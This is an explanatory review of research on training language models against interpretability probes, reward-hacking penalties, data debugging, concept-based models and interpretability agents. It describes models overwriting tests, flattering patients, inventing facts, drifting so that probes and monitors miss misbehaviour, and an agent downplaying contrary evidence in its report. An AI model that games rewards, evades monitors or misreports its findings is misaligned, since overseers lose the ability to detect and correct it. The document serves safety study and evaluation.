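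Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. For harmfulness, the new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The paper's title is therefore accurate at the second level of monitoring. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe failed under the same method, whether or not they updated the probe used in training, so a company that had installed its monitor before training would have to replace it.

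The type of training may also matter. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that ordinary linear probes stayed usable when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They suggest such training rewards a model for keeping the features that distinguish the two. This would fit the small loss of probe accuracy in the sycophancy experiment, where OLMo also learned from pairs.

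### Where the concept goes

When an original probe fails, the model's representation of the concept may have shifted, faded from the layer or taken a form that a linear probe doesn't detect. All three happened in the experiments on birds and backgrounds.

When the researchers penalised one fixed direction throughout training, the background shifted to a different direction, where a new linear probe could find it. But the original probe can still work after a shift. In one of the harmfulness experiments, the direction turned by about 50 degrees and the original probe still scored 0.84.

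After training with some penalties on the last layer, even a new nonlinear probe couldn't detect the background. One of these penalties had the same form as the one that worked against sycophancy. When applied to a middle layer, it left the original background probe almost perfectly accurate. Results for one layer or concept are therefore a poor guide to another. Losing the ability to detect deception could also do harm, unlike losing the ability to detect a misleading background.

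The third outcome came from LEACE, a method that removes the information about a concept that linear probes can detect in a layer. Immediately after the removal, the original probe scored 0.44 and a new linear one 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. Someone who tested only the edited layer with a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

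Developers can try to track a concept that shifts during training by recalculating its direction. In the bird experiments, recalculating every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest group from about 85 to 95 per cent. But Fel and colleagues found a problem with frequent recalculation when they repeatedly tried to remove one concept from a small artificial network. A linear probe could still detect the concept well when they updated the removal every 20 steps or less often. When they updated it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe detected almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe detected the concept almost perfectly and the network still used it. This result comes from one run of a toy model, but it is a reason to test with nonlinear probes after any training that keeps updating its target.

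### Penalties that failed in a coding task

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report worse results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, even though their penalties acted only through the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings where it could earn reward improperly. In the coding task, it could overwrite the tests for its own program. In a medical chat, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When writing biographies, it could add false facts to seem more detailed. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to do these things. The researchers ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems.

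The researchers began with a probe trained on data from outside the coding task. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat, and the trained models did slightly worse at honest coding than the original model. To measure drift, they compared the probe's score on the trained model's activations with its score on the original model's. Scores run from 0 to 1, and negative drift means the trained model's activations score lower.

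To make a more specific probe, they let the model learn to cheat in three unmonitored runs and trained the probe on the results. They then repeated those three runs with the probe in place and added seven runs with new seeds.

| Probe used for the penalty | Average drift | 95% confidence interval | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from outside the task | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 | Took over in most runs |
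| Trained on the coding task, same seeds | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 | Took over in no run |
| Trained on the coding task, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 | Suppressed |

On new seeds, the specific probe suppressed the cheating but still drifted. A developer who checked only the amount of cheating would have called these runs a success. If a monitor raised an alarm at 0.6, an answer that scored 0.8 on the original model would score 0.48 after a drift of −0.32 and go undetected. The probe avoided drift only when the team had already done the same run once without it, which Wong and colleagues consider too expensive for most commercial training.

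Drift appeared only after cheating had become common, so it doesn't explain why the first probe failed. The probe's pattern of errors may matter more. The researchers simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. One that was right only 70 per cent of the time did at least as well as the real probe, even though the real probe had been no less accurate before training. A model can learn which kinds of cheating a real probe repeatedly misses, but it can't learn anything from random mistakes. A vendor's accuracy figure from before training is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work as a penalty.

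Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also tended to produce more drift. With the strongest penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs. Discarding suspicious attempts instead of penalising them prevented drift, although some models still learned to cheat. In the medical chat, a combination of discarding, a more sensitive threshold and easier problems cut cheating by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the improved probe cut cheating by only 9 points.

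### Why the two studies disagree

Goodfire's puzzle experiment most closely matches the coding task because both used reinforcement learning and both tested a penalty applied only through the reward.

| | Fel and colleagues, number puzzles | Wong and colleagues, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-4B |
| Runs per method | 3 | 10 |
| Updates | 150 at the last probe test | 400 |
| Probe | One direction | Small nonlinear network |
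| Probe's training data | The same task, or cheating in software work | Outside data, or the same task |
| Model whose activations the probe reads | The current model, or a separate frozen one | The current model |
| Penalty | Depends on the score relative to other attempts | Fixed, once the score passes a threshold |
| Test of the probe | Accuracy on fixed texts by the original model | Change in score from the original model to the trained one |

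The frozen reader can't explain the whole difference, because Goodfire's original probe held up about equally well when the penalty came from the current model. A frozen reader might still have helped in the coding task, where nobody tried it.

The probe's training data probably explains part of the difference in behaviour, since a probe made for the coding task did stop the cheating. It doesn't explain the drift, which was just as large on new seeds. Another possible explanation is that cheating on Goodfire's puzzles nearly vanished within about ten updates, which left few cheating attempts for which a lower probe score would earn more reward. But the probe made for the coding task also suppressed cheating, and it still drifted.

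Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests. Goodfire's probe fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, so it drifted somewhat too. The texts in that test came from the original model, and a probe might work well on them but fail on what the trained model now writes. Lower probe scores, meanwhile, are harmless if they fall by the same amount for honest and cheating answers and someone resets the threshold. Running both tests on both sets of trained models would show how much the findings conflict.

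The studies differ in model size, length of training and type of probe all at once, so the effect of each remains untested. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their mostly favourable results hold for the largest models and training runs. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had shaped rewards successfully on models of up to a trillion parameters, but gave no figures for how the probes performed.

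### "The most forbidden technique"

Some people who work on AI safety think developers shouldn't train on internal signals at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) named the practice "the most forbidden technique". In a passage quoted in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, he argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on its method of reaching that output or on the tools that analyse the method. People use those tools to detect misbehaviour. He says training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so people lose sight of its reasoning when they most need to see it.

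The best-known evidence concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising signs of cheating in this text could make the reasoning misleading without stopping the cheating. Critics expect the same result from training against a model's activations. A commenter on an essay by Neel Nanda argued that if developers train against a model's internals and no longer see the bad behaviour, they need a held-out detector, one not used in training, to know whether the behaviour has stopped.

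In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda defends this research but doesn't claim that developers should train leading models this way. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs. Internals might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. He adds that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a reliable final test, so the test that critics want to protect may not exist. Later that year he co-wrote the coding study, which is the kind of work the essay called for.

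He was more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, because they might eventually leave a model that no probe can read. The evidence is mixed. Libon and colleagues updated their probes continuously and could still read both concepts with new linear probes, but in Goodfire's toy network, frequent updates defeated linear probes. Another commenter guessed that penalties through the reward would damage more probes than gradients would. Goodfire's measurements suggest the opposite, at least for probes of the same concept.

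Balsam replies to the critics that nobody has a good account of how to produce a safe model without shaping its training. He finds it strange to think that developers will succeed only if they "don't grab the steering wheel", and he wants people to judge each application by how closely its users measure the effects. But he also thinks it would be bad, given current knowledge, to apply these techniques to properties critical to alignment, and he doubts that they would prevent deception if the rest of training strongly rewarded it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* takes a similar middle position, accepting the critics' case against straightforward use on language models but supporting research into other designs. This is partly because human rewards seem to depend on internal beliefs, such as the belief that a distant friend is suffering.

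The two sides therefore disagree less than the slogan suggests, and mainly about whether companies will wait for the research. The commenter who wanted a held-out detector expects AI companies to adopt anything useful unless someone has already proved it harmful.

McGrath also accepts that simply training through a probe teaches a model to fool it. He proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. That would meet the critics' demand if the tools were independent, but they may not be, since in Goodfire's results a penalty at layer 19 damaged probes at many other layers. To test the proposal, researchers would have to choose the second set of tools in advance, keep it out of every training decision and check it on examples where they know the model is misbehaving.

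Balsam thinks it plausible that good monitors could catch and block a model's dangerous behaviour if developers leave its weights unchanged after release. But he argues that monitoring alone could never be enough for models that keep learning while people use them, even if the tools stay accurate, and that developers would have to control what those models learn.

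## Changing the training data or the architecture instead

Penalising a model's activations during training may change the activations without changing the behaviour. Deleting the examples that teach the behaviour avoids this problem, because training then has no penalty to reduce. But developers first have to find those examples, perhaps among hundreds of thousands. Goodfire searches for them using the features of the model it is about to train. Guide Labs intervenes earlier, by building its language model around named concepts.

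### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers often train models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The data record which answer was preferred but not why, so if the preferred answers happen to contain more emojis, the model learns to use more emojis.

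Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a way to find such lessons before training. Goodfire's shorter account for customers, *Predictive Data Debugging*, announces that the company is building the method into Silico. Balsam explained the reasoning to The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks a model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, and that later training mostly increases the likelihood of behaviour the model was already capable of. If so, the concepts active while the model processes an example should be a fair guide to what the example will strengthen. He concedes that this view is somewhat debated.

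Most of the experiments used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open OLMo models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers and trained an SAE on its activations at layer 24. They then ran both answers of every pair through the model and recorded which features were active. Because an SAE may divide one behaviour among many narrow features, they grouped features that tend to be active together.

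For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only on the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only on the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The software averages these scores over the group. Suppose a group for refusals has four features. In one pair, three are active only on the rejected answer and the fourth is active on both. The group scores (−1 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = −0.75, so this pair discourages refusing.

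The software also sorts the pairs by topic and compares each topic with the rest of the data. If refusals average −0.60 on crime stories and 0.05 elsewhere, the difference is −0.65, which predicts that the model will learn to refuse less when a request is written as a crime story. The software needs this comparison because preferred answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, describes each group based on sampled examples, and a person can browse the pairs in the group.

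Another version of the search starts by grouping prompts with similar features. It then checks how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones within each group, which can reveal a habit that appears only with one kind of question.

### What the search found

In many Dolci pairs, a user asks for something harmful presented as fiction, and the preferred answer complies while the rejected one refuses. After training on Dolci, models complied with more harmful requests, as the search had predicted. In one of Goodfire's examples, a user wants to describe a thriller character who has illegally converted a pistol to automatic fire. The model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards. DPO also made models refuse fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

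The prompt-based search found that the model had learned stranger behaviors. After DPO, it praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics and got better at naming the benchmark that a question came from. On sensitive topics, it added more links, nearly all of them invented. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Searching the data is worthwhile because hardly any developer would think to test for that.

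To check the predictions more generally, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between groups, compared with 58 per cent for the prompt-based search. The researchers expected a lower figure for the search because many prompt groups each make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or 260 pairs.

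The 90 per cent figure is good evidence that the shift is predictable, but weaker evidence that SAE features are the best way to predict it. DPO is meant to make answers resemble the preferred ones, so almost anything that differs between preferred and rejected answers, even the number of commas, should tend to shift in the predicted direction. The researchers also used the same SAE to make the predictions and to measure the results, on prompts from the same dataset. Goodfire argues that SAE features are better than having a language model read the data, because the language model has to guess what training will teach. A fair test would use both methods to predict the side effects of a new dataset before anyone trained on it.

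The findings about harmful requests are more convincing because the team checked them on standard safety tests that don't depend on the SAE. OLMo's openness also helped because, according to Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, Goodfire could change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official model.

### Filtering the data or changing the reward

Once developers have found an unwanted lesson, they can delete the pairs responsible, or only the tokens responsible. They can also leave the data alone and subtract a score for the concept from the reward:

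r′ = r − λs

Here *r* is the original reward for an answer, *s* is a score for how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The score can come from a probe or an SAE feature, much as in Goodfire's work on hallucinations. Bhalla and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result. In theory, the best model for a given reward assigns each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

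Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and differ only in that one has emojis, which raise its reward from 1 to 2. With β = 1, training raises the probability of the emoji answer from 50 to 73 per cent. If *s* is 1 for that answer and 0 for the other, a λ of 1 cancels the advantage and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Deleting every pair that rewards emojis would have the same effect. But a λ of 2 lowers the probability to 27 per cent, which deletion can't do. Developers can also reverse a pair's effect by swapping its labels, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one. In related work on OLMo 2, Goodfire tried both deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked examples and swapping their labels.

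The team first tested these repairs on faults it had planted. It altered the data for 5 per cent of the prompts so that the answers mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers. Filtering tokens and shaping the reward both greatly reduced the mentions. Filtering tokens worked less well on broad traits such as overconfidence, which are not tied to particular words. The researchers knew what they had planted and computed its direction from separate examples, so these experiments tested only the repairs, not the search for faults. Goodfire says its search also found the goblins.

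Balsam says filtering and reward shaping had about the same benefits and off-target effects. The experiments on formatting mostly support him. The researchers tried to reduce bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal lines and tables, one at a time. Filtering tokens and shaping the reward did best at returning formatting to its level before DPO, generally with little loss on other benchmarks. But both also reduced other kinds of formatting. A linear probe for bold text, for example, detected formatting in general. SAE features were more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less.

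Reward shaping did better on harmful requests. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of them without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The team trained four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a different dataset, Tulu 3, for the largest. Filtering could only remove the lesson that fiction excuses anything, whereas reward shaping with a large λ could teach the opposite. Balsam's summary therefore applies better to developers who want to block a lesson than to those who want to strengthen a safeguard.

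The team also tried steering the model towards refusal during training. This weakened the refusal direction, so adding it to the finished model had less effect, even when the researchers recomputed the direction. Applying the steering to the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones preserved the direction better.

The repairs mostly failed to fix the behaviours found by the prompt-based search. The best repair reduced each behaviour on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented more links than it had before DPO. Deleting the fan fiction from the preference data didn't fully work either, perhaps because an earlier stage of OLMo's training data contained much more of it. Bhalla and colleagues think such behaviours are hard to isolate because they combine several concepts. For example, praising a bad physics theory overlaps with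 praising any idea, so the model may learn one from examples of the other.

Sycophancy is also hard to trace to particular training examples. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO barely changed general sycophancy, and they found few clear examples of it outside physics. Blank, Ying and colleagues had measured a large increase in OLMo 3, but they used a different test, so both results may be right. If nearly every preference pair contributes a little to sycophancy, as may be the case in OLMo 3's data, deleting the most suspicious pairs won't remove it.

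Balsam says Goodfire has since repeated the work on much larger open models, Kimi K3 and GLM, but he gave no figures.

### Building a model from named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose the concepts before training the model to use them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) explains that experts label examples of each concept, the model learns to predict the concepts, and these predictions constrain its answer.

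A model for knee X-rays might estimate the size of any bone spurs and the width of the joint, then calculate the severity of arthritis from those two estimates alone. If a doctor sees that the model has counted a shadow as a bone spur, she can set that estimate to zero, which changes the calculated severity. Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that experts' edits significantly improved a model's results on knee osteoarthritis. However, someone has to choose and label the concepts the model estimates, and a list made for knee X-rays is of little use for X-rays of the lungs.

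Labelling by hand is impractical for a language model, which may have to write about anything. The essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, revised March 2026) describes Atlas, software that labels training text automatically. Adebayo is the chief executive of Guide Labs, which has published a sample of 10 billion tokens labelled with 16,790 concepts.

Guide Labs released its language model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in missing tokens instead of always adding the next one. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes a "concept module" that every prediction has to pass through. Adebayo says the model represents about 33,000 concepts that it learned from labels and about 100,000 that it learned without them. A residual holds whatever the concepts miss.

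Suppose the model has to fill the gap in "The tenant must pay the ___ on Friday". The concept "tenancy law" has a strength of 2 and adds 1.5 points per unit to the score for "rent". The concept "money" has a strength of 1 and adds 0.8 per unit, and the residual adds 0.4. The score for "rent" is 3 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 4.2, most of which comes from tenancy law. Setting that concept to zero lowers the score to 1.2. Raising its strength on an unrelated prompt makes legal words more likely. Adebayo reports steering a neutral prompt towards tenancy law, coffee or engine mechanics in this way.

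Guide Labs also uses the concepts to correct harmful answers. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes an audit that identifies the concepts behind an answer and traces the answer to training documents. An engineer then suppresses the concepts while the model runs. Adebayo says the documents include forum posts that led to harmful content and academic papers that supplied specialist knowledge. But a document may resemble an answer without having influenced it. The most direct way to prove influence would be to retrain the model without the document, much as Goodfire retrained models on filtered data.

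### The evidence for Steerling

Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts cut harmful outputs from 80 to 29 per cent, more than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples did. The starting rate was probably high in part because Guide Labs released a base model, which lacks the extra training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions. A buyer would also need to know how the suppression affects harmless requests on the same subjects, such as a question about why fertiliser can explode.

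Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model's performance as "within range of models trained on 2–7× more data", while Adebayo's later essay gives 1.5 to 7 times, or roughly 2 to 9.5 trillion tokens. "Within range" could mean that Steerling scores lower. The comparison also doesn't show how much the concept module lowers performance. Measuring that would require an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text.

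*Steerling-8B*, a critical forum post named after the announcement, suggests that the model may only appear interpretable. Guide Labs seems to train the internal concepts to match their labels, which the post describes as "the most forbidden technique". The concepts might then have no effect on the model's decisions.

If Steerling adds up its scores as Guide Labs describes, an active concept affects the output. But the concept may carry more information than its label suggests. For example, "Tenancy law" might also be stronger when the landlord is in the wrong. According to the post, the concepts come after the model's last ordinary layer. If so, the scores show which concepts produced a word, but not how the earlier layers arrived at those concepts.

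Nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have tested the company's figures, although the weights are public. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a desktop machine, so independent tests should be affordable. Guide Labs did not release the training code, so its claims about training are harder to check than its claims about steering.

### Choosing between data and architecture

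| | Predictive data debugging | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must know in advance | No list of concepts, but someone has to recognise an unwanted lesson | About 33,000 concepts, which software labels in the training data |
| Concepts nobody named | The SAE may find them, and a language model then describes them | The model learns about 100,000, and the residual holds the rest |
| Main cost | An SAE, one pass over the data and a new round of preference training | Training a language model from the start |
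| Can it treat an existing model? | Yes, with the data and a copy from before preference training | No |

For most companies, data debugging is cheaper than training a model like Steerling. If each of Dolci's 260,000 pairs has 2,000 tokens, the model has to process 520 million tokens, about 1/2,600 of the number Guide Labs used to train Steerling. The developer also has to train an SAE, but can reuse it on other datasets for the same model. But every correction requires another training run, whereas a Steerling user can suppress a concept immediately.

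Steerling's labels also give a developer a more stable list of concepts than an SAE whose features change between training runs. But the labels don't cover every concept the model learned. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that it learned without labels, including British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode (text garbled by a failed character conversion). These are easy to recognise once someone looks, but looking through 100,000 concepts is a lot of work.

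Both methods can miss a behaviour that matches none of their concepts. If the SAE has no feature for it, Goodfire's search doesn't indicate that anything is missing. In Steerling, the behaviour could depend on the residual, in which case suppressing concepts would not stop it. But Steerling shows how much the residual contributes to each prediction, so a buyer can measure how much of the model's output the concepts don't explain.

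## How editing results are checked, in companies and in research

Most of the evidence for Steerling comes from Guide Labs, as does most of the evidence for Goodfire's edits from Goodfire. University researchers also report on their own methods, and self-reported results aren't necessarily wrong, but outsiders need a way to find mistakes. It helps them to know who chose the examples, whether the team also tried simpler methods, what side effects it looked for and whether anyone has repeated the work.

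| | Drink-driving neuron | Mechanistic Shaping on sycophancy | Hidden-objective audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Goodfire, from a public list of odd answers | Goodfire, using an open model's training | Anthropic, which planted the fault |
| Simpler methods tried | None reported | Filtering the data, lowering the reward, slower training | A team without SAEs and, later, an ordinary search |
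| Side effects | "None", without figures | Six benchmarks | Not applicable |
| Code or model released | None known | Public code | An open version of the model |
| Repeated by others | Not as far as is known | Not as far as is known | Yes, on Llama 3.3 70B |

Goodfire did both the neuron edit and the sycophancy experiment. Balsam described the neuron edit in an interview, while Fel and colleagues wrote a paper on the sycophancy experiment and linked to their code. Balsam says Goodfire has published nearly all of its research. The papers report failures, such as penalties that didn't reduce sycophancy and probes that stopped working.

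The sales material omits some of this detail. Goodfire says on its home page that the work on hallucinations caused "no degradation in standard benchmarks". The paper's benchmarks roughly support that, but they weren't designed to measure how often the version with the 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations interrupts its own answers.

### The missing test of Silico

Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have published an evaluation of Silico. On its product page, Goodfire promises to "diagnose failures before they occur in production" but gives no test figures. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that an independent audit found no exceptions, but the audit covered security, not whether the edits work.

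Cameron Berg, an early user of Silico, studied whether models notice when someone inserts a concept into their activations. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the models apparently couldn't tell whether anything had been inserted, but could name the concept when asked. The projects users have shared show that people can run interesting experiments with Silico, but not how often its agents reach the right conclusion. One way to find out would be to plant faults in several models and compare how well Silico, a human researcher and a general coding agent diagnose them.

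### A wrong explanation with a working edit

An edit can pass its tests even if the agent that made it has misunderstood the model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that nearly made this kind of mistake. Agents had to find the SAE feature that best represented a given concept. For cats, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that activated at 32.92 on sentences about the animal. It then tried other phrases and got 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it.

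Suppose the agent had stopped before trying those phrases, and a customer had used the feature to stop a model from talking about cats. If every test prompt contained the word "cat", the edit might have worked on all of them. More prompts of the same kind would have made the customer more confident without exposing the mistake. To expose it, the customer would have needed prompts for which the two explanations predict different results.

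| Prompt contains | If the feature stands for cats | If it stands for the letters "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | The edit acts | The edit acts |
| "kitten" | The edit acts | The edit does nothing |
| "catalytic converter" | The edit does nothing | The edit acts |

An edit can also appear to work because it disrupts the model. For example, if an edit meant to stop a model from talking about cats makes it produce gibberish, the model will stop talking about cats whether or not the edited feature represents them. Tan and colleagues controlled for this by also pushing the activations equally far in a random direction. If the random push has the same effect, the edit's success is not evidence for the explanation of the feature.

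### How well agents interpret models

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on 20 concepts, including Portuguese text, job advertisements and clinical symptoms. Each agent wrote its own example texts, measured which of 131,072 features in a Gemma model were active on them, and submitted one feature. The researchers then compared the submitted feature with a reference feature that experts had chosen.

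The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for choosing features that separate the concept from similar texts, close to the experts' 98.92. For steering, the best agent score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts. The steering score is based on a language model's grade, from 0 to 4, of how strongly an answer expresses the concept. The best agent's features raised that grade by about 1.3 points over the control, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features.

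The steering gap may exaggerate the agents' weakness, because they could measure activations but couldn't try steering before submitting a feature, whereas some of the reference features came from public steering presets. An agent in Silico can run the edit and try again.

More worryingly, agents sometimes ran a good experiment and misread the result. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms although the feature's activation was 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms. The agent dismissed that reading as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered with the feature, a request for a self-introduction produced a rambling patient history. Opus 5 also chose a feature for Portuguese that was more active on an English translation than on the Portuguese original. Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese.

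Testing an agent on questions that researchers have already answered can make it look better than it is. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain the parts of six circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together. Its explanations matched the published ones often enough to seem competitive with human experts. But the language model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, had apparently memorised at least one of the published explanations and could guess others from superficial clues. The model also did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments.

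Some of the published answers were doubtful too. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to that token in only 42 per cent of the 150 ordinary texts they checked. An agent could therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer that differed from the published one.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a way to evaluate agents' interpretability research by examining the experiments as well as the written account. Its checklist includes whether the conclusion matches the results, a check that GLM-5.2's report on clinical symptoms would have failed. But ten of the tasks repeat well-known studies, so agents could be giving memorised answers there too.

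### Agents on open questions and measured tasks

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided memorised answers by using two papers that weren't yet public. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days and $3,000 of credit for running the model, with separate credit for GPUs. The papers' authors reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission and rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

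The agents did all the engineering. They fixed GPU problems, ran hundreds of experiments and dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. They were much worse at deciding what the experiments had established. In one case, an agent was looking for a way to detect a change in the character of the data given to a tabular model. It tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that they didn't help and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A Silico customer could make an expensive mistake by accepting a similar conclusion about a fault in its own model.

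The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the experiments. Balsam says Silico uses several agents in loops to make up for the weaknesses of a single one. The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an agent or a person must also change the plan once a flaw is found.

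Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all of the same failures.

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small models, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. The agents mostly looked for better training methods rather than using interpretability, although some of their methods against jailbreaks edited a refusal direction. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

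The leading method for each fault also improved the score on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The gains generally held in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For the seven faults on which human researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods and because their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

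The two studies differ in what counts as success. Chen and colleagues could measure sycophancy with benchmarks, so an agent could make progress without understanding why a method worked. Kirgis and colleagues wanted an answer to a question, and the agent had no benchmark to check its answer against. Silico offers to do both kinds of work. An agent asked to make a model repeat itself less can measure the repetition, but if asked why the model repeats itself, it may return a persuasive but false explanation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that both humans and agents could miss such errors, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe.

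Balsam warned that even a brilliant agent can miss a decisive detail. He thinks people are still needed to tell adequate answers from great ones and to decide when to push back or abandon a line of work. He advises new users to start with small experiments and give the agents more freedom as they come to trust them.

### Internal readings at the leading laboratories

Laboratories publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested its abilities and safety, and some of these cards now cover interpretability. The list of techniques in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, by way of another writer's guide.

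Balsam says Anthropic already uses probes, which read a model's internals, to help decide when to pass a user's request from Mythos to Opus, a less capable model. A mistaken reading there may give one user a worse answer, but one used to judge whether a model is safe to release could do far more harm.

Chen and colleagues judged whole models by their behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, then compared the trained model with the released Opus in simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. The early version scored 65 per cent on their alignment measure, and the released one scored 72 per cent. They also rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being tested. Nanda has suggested that internal readings could reveal such awareness, but Balsam doubts that any simple part of a model's activations provides a complete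 account.

### An acceptance test for one edit

An insurer might have a chatbot that gives in when customers insist on something false about their policies, and a vendor might offer to edit the model so that it stops. Before seeing the edited model, the insurer would write down its tests and pass marks, without showing the vendor the test prompts. It would also write the best instruction it can, telling the unedited model to correct mistaken customers politely. The insurer would use this prompted model as the baseline because prompting beat steering in AxBench and costs much less than an edit. With more time, it could also fine-tune a copy of the model on the vendor's examples.

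| Test | What the insurer runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | 400 false claims, written by staff who haven't seen the vendor's examples | The edited model gives in less often than the prompted one, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Related tasks | 400 true claims by customers | The edited model accepts at least 95% |
| Unrelated abilities | 149 everyday requests that the original model handles reliably | No failures |
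| Long conversations | 200 conversations with a false claim after fifty exchanges | The edited model gives in at most 10% of the time |
| Further training | All of the above, after the next routine fine-tuning | The same marks |

Suppose the edited model agrees with 8 per cent of the false claims and the prompted model agrees with 15 per cent. With 400 claims each, the difference is 7 points, give or take 4.4, so the edit passes. With only 100 claims each, the margin would be 8.8 points, and the insurer couldn't rule out that the prompt was just as good. The test includes true claims to detect a model that contradicts every customer.

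The 149 everyday requests are enough to detect an edit that spoils 2 per cent of them. Each request then has a 98 per cent chance of escaping damage, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests all escape is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the insurer needs

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

which rounds up to 149, or about 150. With 50 requests, the insurer would miss the problem 36 per cent of the time.

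Because this test allows no failures, an edit that spoils only 0.5 per cent of requests would fail it about half the time. If the insurer can accept a 0.5 per cent failure rate, it could run 236 requests and allow one failure. An edit that spoils 2 per cent of requests would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing, but one that spoils 0.5 per cent would now pass about two times in three.

Chen and colleagues used a more lenient check on general ability. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. With 1,000 questions and scores near 50 per cent, each interval extends about 3 points either way, so a model that dropped 5 points would pass because the intervals would still overlap. This check is reasonable for screening many methods, but a buyer needs evidence that any drop is small.

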